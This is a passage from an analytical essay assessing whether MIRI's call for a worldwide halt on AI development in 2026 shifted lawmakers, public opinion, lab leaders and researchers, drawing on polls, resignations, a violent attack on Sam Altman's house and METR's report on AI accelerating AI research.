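Employees who applied Soares's standard for companies to themselves would have to say publicly what they believed and urge their employer to work for a halt. They could do that without leaving, if the company allowed it. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers softened their words for the press but expressed fear in private. Mowshowitz thinks the companies discourage current staff from speaking, mainly through social pressure, and noted that a recent set of interviews about extinction risk featured mostly former employees.

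Coxon doesn't fit Alexander's definition either. He resigned alone and raised awareness, but he asked for coordination between companies and suggested a temporary ban on improving models. These proposals are much closer to Amodei's pacing than to MIRI's halt.

### Did MIRI change what people could say?

MIRI's admirers credit it with making extinction a respectable subject. The best evidence is Mowshowitz's report that Representative Greg Casar became convinced of the danger directly through Yudkowsky and Soares's book, before the events of the summer. Soares told New York magazine that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, but that about six members of Congress came through a September meeting planned with just one, "frantically asking a bunch of questions".

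Soares's story is also evidence that something other than MIRI's work drew the crowd. The book had been out for about a year, but the crowd came only after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which reached more than 125 million views on X. The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year, roughly the period in which MIRI had been promoting its book. So MIRI probably had more effect on what a few lawmakers understood when the news came than on how many people were paying attention.

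Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, though AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. In another national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Because that figure combines slowing, which is Amodei's position, with stopping, which is MIRI's, the result doesn't show how many people want a halt.

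MIRI may also have helped people it disagrees with. After Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that a summary with three million views presented Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes. If nobody had been demanding a worldwide shutdown, Amodei's own warnings might have looked like the extreme position. This is plausible, but one viral post is slight evidence for it.

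### Did MIRI lose credibility?

When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates who favours a pause, feared that if alignment appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other reasons for slowing down. He also feared that everyone else who had called for a pause would suffer by association. Someone from MIRI replied that its staff would say what they believed, and that they ought to lose credibility if their predictions were bad.

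Dai's prediction has not had a fair test, because there were more visible failures of control than visible successes in 2026. MIRI's reputation in Washington can't have suffered much, since lawmakers were asking Soares for meetings. The damage is easier to find among specialists, both in the FAR.AI interviews and in reviews by people who shared MIRI's fears but found the book's argument thin. In Bensinger's quarrel with other safety researchers in April 2026, even some who supported a pause thought he had treated them unfairly, though they continued to support one.

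The most serious charge is that such warnings could encourage violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. A writer at Transformer suggested that someone who believed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book might see arson as the lesser evil. MIRI's opponents can use the attack against it, but the book's argument doesn't support such violence, because harming one chief executive would leave every other company free to continue.

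According to Mowshowitz, by October opponents were attacking anyone connected with AI safety, and effective altruism was their main target. They barely distinguished people who wanted a halt from people who worked at the labs. This weakens the idea that moderate advocates could have protected themselves by keeping their distance from MIRI.

### Why the lab leaders moved

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown, AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither came from MIRI, and he continued to reject a pause. Pressure from staff may have affected the timing, since Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published his essay and more than a thousand lab employees signed their letter in July. A lab leader has little to gain by admitting that a critic changed his mind, but nothing in these events suggests that MIRI changed Amodei's.

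Researchers outside the companies also changed their views because of new evidence. In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and many people shortened their forecasts in response. Mowshowitz wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now took an intelligence explosion in 2027 as his baseline, though Mowshowitz thought people were changing their forecasts too much. METR has the trust and access to make such measurements partly because it works with the companies, and its report led people to shorten their forecasts when MIRI's arguments had not persuaded them.
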